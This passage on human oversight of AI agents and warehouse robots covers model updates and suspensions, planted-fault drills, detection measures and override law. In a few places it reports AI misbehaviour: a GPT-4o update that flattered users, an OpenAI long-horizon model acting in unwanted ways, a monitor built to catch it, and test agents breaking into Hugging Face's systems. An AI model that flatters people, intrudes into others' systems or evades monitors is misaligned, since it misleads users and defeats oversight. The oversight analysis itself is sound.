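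Many systems seem to lack an adequate way to stop. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) used two language models to classify reports of harm involving AI, and found no stop in roughly 80% of 1,213 incidents. Where a stop was possible but absent, the gap was mostly technical for agents and mostly legal or institutional for informational and economic harms. The percentages are rough because the classification was automatic.

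### Updates that the supplier chooses

Suppliers often offer a model both as a dated version and under a moving name. A dated version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, keeps referring to the same trained model. A moving name, such as gpt-4o, refers to whichever version the supplier currently assigns to it.

If the harness calls the model by a moving name, which points to whichever version is current, the version can change in the middle of a task because the harness sends a new request at every step. The new version then continues a plan that the old one wrote. For work that matters, a company should choose a dated version, test any replacement on the company's own tasks, and switch versions only between tasks, much as the warehouse robots finish a fetch before loading an update.

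A dated version only delays the change. The warehouse can keep version 12 until the supplier retires it, as suppliers eventually do with old models. The warehouse then has to move to another version and cannot go back.

Access can also end without warning. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez recounts that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, three days after Fable 5's public release. Access returned in stages, and by the last stage, on 1 July, Fable 5 was available worldwide again. A company whose agents relied on Fable 5 could have been without it for 19 days, whichever version it had chosen.

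The supplier can also change how a model behaves without retraining it. Fable 5 ran with classifiers, programs that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained another classifier to block a known way round the safeguards. An agent could therefore behave differently in July even though the model's name had not changed.

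When an update goes wrong, users who receive new versions automatically depend on the supplier to roll it back. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and on 28 April began a rollback that took about a day. It later explained that results from automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

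A staged release can miss a fault like this because people often like flattery, so the usual satisfaction scores may rise. The testers' unease should have carried more weight. The rollback came too late for anyone who had already acted on bad advice. An agent running on the same version could also have sent e-mails or made payments that a rollback could not undo.

### Stopping every copy

A supplier can override every agent that runs on a model by suspending access to the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such suspension within the company. OpenAI had given some staff a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. The model behaved in unwanted ways that earlier tests had not revealed, so OpenAI suspended access.

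Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs. Yue's lost instruction was a similar failure. OpenAI also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to an unacceptable result. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. Agents in the fleet can therefore get human help without having to request it.

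OpenAI tested the new safeguards on a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks after access resumed. The results are encouraging, but OpenAI published no detection rate or count of false alarms, and it admits that the first version was deliberately cautious and interrupted work unnecessarily.

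Pausing training is a different kind of override, but like a freeze on releases, it does not by itself stop agents that are already working. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic reported pausing some of its higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause that also covered running its most capable models with tools, which does affect working agents.

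A supplier can stop its agents only if it can identify them as its own. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Suppliers therefore need records that connect each outside action to an agent and a model version. The services that agents use still need their own defences.

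Suspending a model also stops every customer's agent, even partway through a task. The courier agent may have cancelled 60 bookings without making new ones, and the supplier cannot know this. The company should keep the list of unfinished deliveries outside the agent, so that an employee can find it and telephone the courier.

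## Testing the arrangement and meeting legal requirements

A list of unfinished deliveries helps only if the employee who has to phone the courier knows where to find it. The company can test this by suspending the office agent on a quiet afternoon and watching what the employee does. It also needs to rehearse takeovers, hand-backs and rollbacks in the warehouse, and to take a few measurements to tell whether they work. The law requires some of this, though how much depends on the country and the machine.

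### Numbers that mislead

With seven operators, the mean wait for help in the warehouse is 29 seconds, but by the same Erlang C formula, one call in 100 waits more than five minutes. At 100 calls an hour, that is about one such wait an hour. The company should therefore report the 99th percentile and the longest wait. Some driverless-vehicle firms gave the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey only an average for their connection delay, which likewise doesn't show how long the worst delays are.

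Leaving unanswered requests out of the average because they have no takeover time also makes the service look faster. If a robot parks itself after ten minutes without an answer, the company should count that as a wait of at least ten minutes. The company should also record both when the robot confirms the transfer and when the operator gives her first command.

The share of takeovers that end safely depends mostly on the routine ones. Suppose one of 990 routine takeovers goes wrong, along with four of ten difficult ones. The overall success rate is 99.5%, but operators succeed in only 60% of the difficult cases. Testers also need to define when a takeover ends. If it ends at the hand-back, it counts as a success even when the robot hits a shelf ten seconds later.

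A missed intervention is one that a human should have made but did not. A wrong intervention is one that was unnecessary or left things worse. The company has to report the two together, because an operator could avoid all wrong interventions by never stepping in, or all missed ones by stopping every robot. Both are hard to count. The company can find wrong interventions by simulating what the robot would have done, as described earlier, and missed ones by deliberately introducing faults and checking whether operators step in.

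### When interventions fall

The number of interventions is hard to interpret. Suppose operators also watch camera pictures between calls and step in when they notice trouble, 300 times a week under version 12 and 200 times under version 13. Version 13 may be better, or the operators may be missing more problems, because months of good behaviour have made them less watchful or because version 13 fails in ways they do not recognise.

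To find out, the company plants 100 faults in the week before the update and 100 in the week after. Operators catch 90 in the first week and 70 in the second. If they catch real faults at the same rate as planted ones, and every recorded intervention was for a real fault, the number of real faults each week is the number of interventions divided by that week's catch rate.

| | Version 12 | Version 13 |
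|---|---|---|
| Recorded interventions | 300 | 200 |
| Planted faults caught, out of 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Estimated real faults | 300/0.90 = 333 | 200/0.70 = 286 |
| Estimated real faults missed | 33 | 86 |

Interventions fell by a third, but faults fell by only 14%, and the number of uncaught faults more than doubled. If the operators had still caught 90% of faults, they would have intervened about 257 times. Of the drop of 100 interventions, 43 therefore came from the better model and 57 from poorer monitoring. If the operators had caught only 60 planted faults, the estimate for version 13 would be 333 real faults, which is no improvement.

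That last case is plausible. If operators catch 70 of 100 planted faults, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 78%, so the company cannot be sure that version 13 reduced faults. It can be fairly sure that the operators are catching a smaller share of faults, because chance alone would produce a drop from 90 to 70 less than once in 1,000 times.

The drop does not show why they catch less. They may have become more reluctant to step in, or less able to tell trouble from normal work. The company can separate these by also showing operators 100 odd but harmless scenes, such as a robot waiting for a colleague to pass, and counting how many they interrupt. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, combines the two shares into one measure of how well people tell the difference:

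d′ = z(H) − z(F).

H is the share of faults they catch, and F is the share of harmless scenes they interrupt. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is about 1.3.

| | Faults caught | Harmless scenes interrupted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 12 | 90% | 20% | 2.1 |
| Version 13, if operators are more reluctant | 70% | 5% | 2.2 |
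| Version 13, if they are less able to tell | 70% | 20% | 1.4 |

Operators who are only reluctant to intervene can still tell trouble from normal work as well as before, so the company can ask them to step in sooner. If d′, which measures that ability, has fallen, the same request would mostly produce more wrong interventions, and the operators need practice with version 13 or a better display.

### Planting faults

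Airports already test baggage screeners this way. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. The warehouse can add simulated robots to the operators' screens, so nobody has to create a real hazard. The software should tell the operator immediately afterwards that the fault was planted, and it must keep the episode out of the training data.

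The test result depends on which faults the company chooses. Operators already know the faults in last year's records, so a test made of those would overstate how well they catch new ones. The company needs two sets of faults. The first should contain the same kinds of fault in every test, so that the company can compare versions, but with different examples each time so that nobody remembers them. The second should come from situations where the new version behaves differently from the old one.

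People also miss rare things more often than common ones. Adding a hundred planted faults to about 300 real ones increases the number of faults on the screens by a third, which probably makes operators more alert than usual. Spreading the planted faults over several weeks would reduce this effect, but the company would wait longer for the results. Managers should not use the results to discipline individual operators, because the operators would then soon learn to interrupt everything.

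Where robots call for help themselves, a fault is handled only if the robot calls and the operator responds correctly. If the robot calls for 95% of faults and the operator responds correctly to 90% of those calls, the arrangement handles 85.5% of faults. The company should measure the two rates separately, because retraining can affect the robot's calls without changing the operators' skill, or the reverse.

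### Drills

| Drill | What the company does | What counts as a pass | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | Shows operators simulated robots going wrong | Operators catch about as many as under the last version | Continuously, with a count for each version |
| Loss of the link | Cuts a test robot's connection while an operator is driving it | The robot brakes and stays stopped, and her screen shows that the connection has gone | Monthly |
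| Many simultaneous calls | Sends 80 simulated calls within a minute | Staff stop assigning jobs and try any group command on one or two robots first | Every three months |
| Update during human control | Releases a test version while an operator is driving | The robot keeps its version until she hands back control | Monthly |
| Failed rollback | Makes one of ten test robots reject the old version | Staff notice from the robot's own report of its version, and park it | Every three months |

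These intervals are a starting point, and the company should shorten them for any drill that fails. It should also repeat a drill whenever it changes something the drill tests. Monday's update usually replaces only the model, so the planted faults and the 20-minute test of the stop command are enough. New robot software or a new network requires the link and update drills. The company should repeat the drill with many simultaneous calls if it changes the thresholds for calling help, reduces the number of operators or adds a second warehouse. If it changes the desk software, it should repeat all five drills, because each depends on what operators see and press.

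Operators who expect a drill will be at their desks and paying attention, so some drills should come without warning. Somebody on the warehouse floor must still know about each one and be able to end it if a real emergency occurs. Eighty simulated calls would keep all seven operators busy while real robots also need help, so a good time for a drill is the change of shift, when two crews are in the building. During the drill, a colleague should phone the company posing as a firefighter whose way is blocked by a robot, to test the emergency line, which can also back up, as San Francisco's dispatchers discovered.

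Talking through a scenario in a tabletop exercise takes less effort than a live drill and helps settle who may freeze a release. It cannot show how long each step takes or whether the person with that authority can be reached at night.

### Records for an investigator

If robot 57 hit a ladder twenty seconds after an operator handed back control, an investigator would need to reconstruct what the operator saw and did, as well as what the robot was doing.

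| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| Who was in control? | Every takeover and hand-back, with its number, the operator and the time the robot confirmed it |
| Which version was running? | The versions of the model, the robot software and the desk software, and any hold or freeze |
| What did the operator see? | The pictures, labels and warnings as her screen displayed them, and how old they were |
| What did each of them try to do? | Her commands, with the times they left the desk and reached the robot, and the policy's proposed actions, including any the robot discarded |
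| Why did she step in? | The robot's request, her answer and the reason code |
| What else was going on? | The length of the queue, her earlier calls that shift and any drill in progress |

Companies are most likely to lose the record of what the expert saw on screen. A log of the robot's state does not include the desk's display, and engineers who try to recreate it months later may be using newer desk software. Recording the screen is affordable. At 2 megabits a second, 100 three-minute calls an hour produce 4.5 gigabytes, or about 39 terabytes in a year of continuous work.

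The desks and robots must also have accurate, synchronized clocks. If the clocks differ by half a second, an investigator may not be able to tell whether a robot began to turn before or after the operator's last command. Each robot should keep its own copy of the recent record, because the link may fail during an accident.

### The law on human override

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. The Act classes AI as high-risk in certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and in some products whose safety depends on it. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and remain aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop it in a safe state. Article 26 requires organisations that use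 such systems to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that delays them, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

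Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to driverless cars. The Act leaves vehicles to the EU's vehicle laws and only obliges lawmakers to take its requirements into account when they write new ones. Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines the role of remote intervention operator. DGITM (2024), the French government's transport directorate, explains that French rules add a supervisor who checks that operators follow the procedures. Whether Article 14 covers a warehouse robot depends on the robot's safety functions and on EU machinery law, so a company should settle that before planning around either date.

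California has much more detailed rules, which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved on 28 April 2026, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Under the DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a remote driver performs part or all of the driving in real time, while a remote assistant gives information or advice.

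| Requirement | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| State permit | Yes | No |
| Driving licence | Valid for the past three years, with limits on violations and crashes | Valid |
| Training and certification for each type of task | Yes | Yes |
| Company must assess the risk of fatigue | Yes | Not listed |
| Must be able to immobilise the vehicle and bring it to a controlled stop | Yes | Yes |

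The rule for assistants does not specify which country must have issued the licence. The company must explain how it decides how many assistants must be available. Its safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, must state the average and maximum delay between vehicle and assistant. The safety case must also describe how the company tests its incident plans, for example with dry runs.

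California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same staffing rules once a service opens to the public. Since 1 July 2026, companies running driverless cars have also had to certify that remote staff answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds. When an emergency official tells a company to keep its cars out of an area, the company must pass the instruction to its fleet within two minutes. These rules address much of what went wrong in the San Francisco blackout, but they set no time limit for answering requests from the cars.

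Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention. A car would therefore fall outside the definition if an operator watched it with her hand on a brake control, but might not if she only waited for calls. When nobody in the vehicle is responsible for it, the Act provides for licensed operators who must detect and deal with problems. Much of the detail depends on further regulations, and the government has aimed for full implementation in the second half of 2027. No UK rule expressly requires a driver to be inside the vehicle, but the rule that drivers must have proper control and a full view of the road ahead was not designed for someone watching a screen.

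The UN's vehicle regulations are also changing. On 30 July 2026, the UN sent the countries concerned a draft Regulation 185 on automated driving (United Nations, 2026). It will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. Manufacturers would need audited safety management covering the whole life of the system (UN News, 2026), and vehicles would have to store safety-relevant data (Global Issues, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

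Its treatment of remote staff is thin. The text refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to a proposal described in *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. The drafting group could not agree on definitions of "remote intervention" and "remote interaction". Under a later proposal, in the site's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, guidance would state that the two terms mean the same thing. Under either term, the vehicle keeps driving while a person helps with a tactical decision.

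The United States is not a party to the UN agreement. Its road safety regulator is collecting comments until 31 July 2027 on new voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on remote assistance, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *US Activity on Update to the Automated Driving System Guidance*.

### The law on updates

Before a high-risk system goes on the EU market, its provider has to show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. A later change counts as a substantial modification and requires a new assessment if it alters the system's purpose, or if it affects compliance and the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

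A weekly update could qualify, but the company would have to state what retraining may change, within what limits, and how it checks the changes. Stating only that "the model will improve" would hardly be enough. A version that starts pushing through hanging film, where earlier versions stopped, would probably fall outside such a plan.

Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take measures against any such feedback loops. For example, if robots avoid an aisle and so collect no data there, the next version of the model may avoid it even more.

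The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a similar idea to medical devices. Since the law changed in December 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application. In its guidance, the agency asks for a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A plan might let a company retrain a scan-reading program on images from new hospitals as long as the program still finds at least 92% of tumours. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

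UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, covers software updates in vehicles and regulates the update process more than the content. A manufacturer needs a certified system for managing updates. The system must record the software versions relevant to a vehicle's approval and check that an update is compatible with each vehicle that will receive it. If installing an update while driving could be unsafe, the manufacturer must ensure that the vehicle cannot be driven until the installation ends. If an update fails, the vehicle must return to its previous software version or enter a safe state. The manufacturer must also tell the vehicle's user what the update changes.

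### Gaps between the two

California's rules show the separation most clearly. A company must report any change to its remote staff within ten business days. It needs an amended permit before it adds roads, hours or vehicle models, or raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. The California DMV's list of changes that require an amendment does not include retraining the model within those limits. Remote staff must pass training on the automated driving system, but the rules do not require more training when that system changes, so a company could replace the policy in every car overnight without teaching remote staff what changed.

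The deployment rules also bar customer-owned vehicles from driving themselves on public roads until they have the latest required updates that the manufacturer has tested and released. This could conflict with a human command, because the rules make no exception for a car that someone is helping when the update arrives. A manufacturer could avoid the conflict by releasing the update to that car only after the episode ends.

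California requires companies to save sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision and keep it for three years. That data would not show an assistant's screen or her answer. The requirement also would not apply if a wrong answer led to an illegal manoeuvre without a crash, as at the school bus in Texas. The state can demand details of such incidents, including the software version, but the company can supply only the records it kept.

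Regulation 156 would prevent an update from interrupting a vehicle's controls halfway through a turn, but it doesn't require a remote operator to hand the vehicle back to the same software version she took it from. Its definition of a vehicle user includes a fleet manager's employees, so a company could apparently meet its duty to explain an update by telling only its depot staff and not its remote operators. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* (2026) shows that the UN group has listed remote assistance and system updates as separate items for future work.

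The EU Act comes closer to connecting human oversight with updates. Instructions for a high-risk system must describe the changes its provider has planned, and Article 14's oversight requirements continue to apply after each change. But no provision requires anyone to test whether the people overseeing the system still catch errors after an update. Article 15's rule on feedback loops covers the system's own outputs, not human corrections. An operator's mistake that spreads to 200 robots through training therefore seems to fall outside the rule's wording, although the Act's general duties on data quality and risk management might still cover it.

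Change plans for medical devices could have the same weakness. A plan that only forbids a drop in accuracy would permit an update like the one in the earlier hospital example, which was more accurate overall but wrong about patients for whom the doctor trusted the software. The FDA can require new labelling as a device changes. This would help if doctors read it, but it would not measure what they notice.

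A company can include that measurement in its own change plan. Simulated robots can run version 13 before any real one does, so the company could test all seven operators on 100 planted faults in the week before the release. If they normally catch 90%, they would catch 84 or fewer by chance only about 4% of the time. The company could hold back any version with a result that low until the operators have practised with it.
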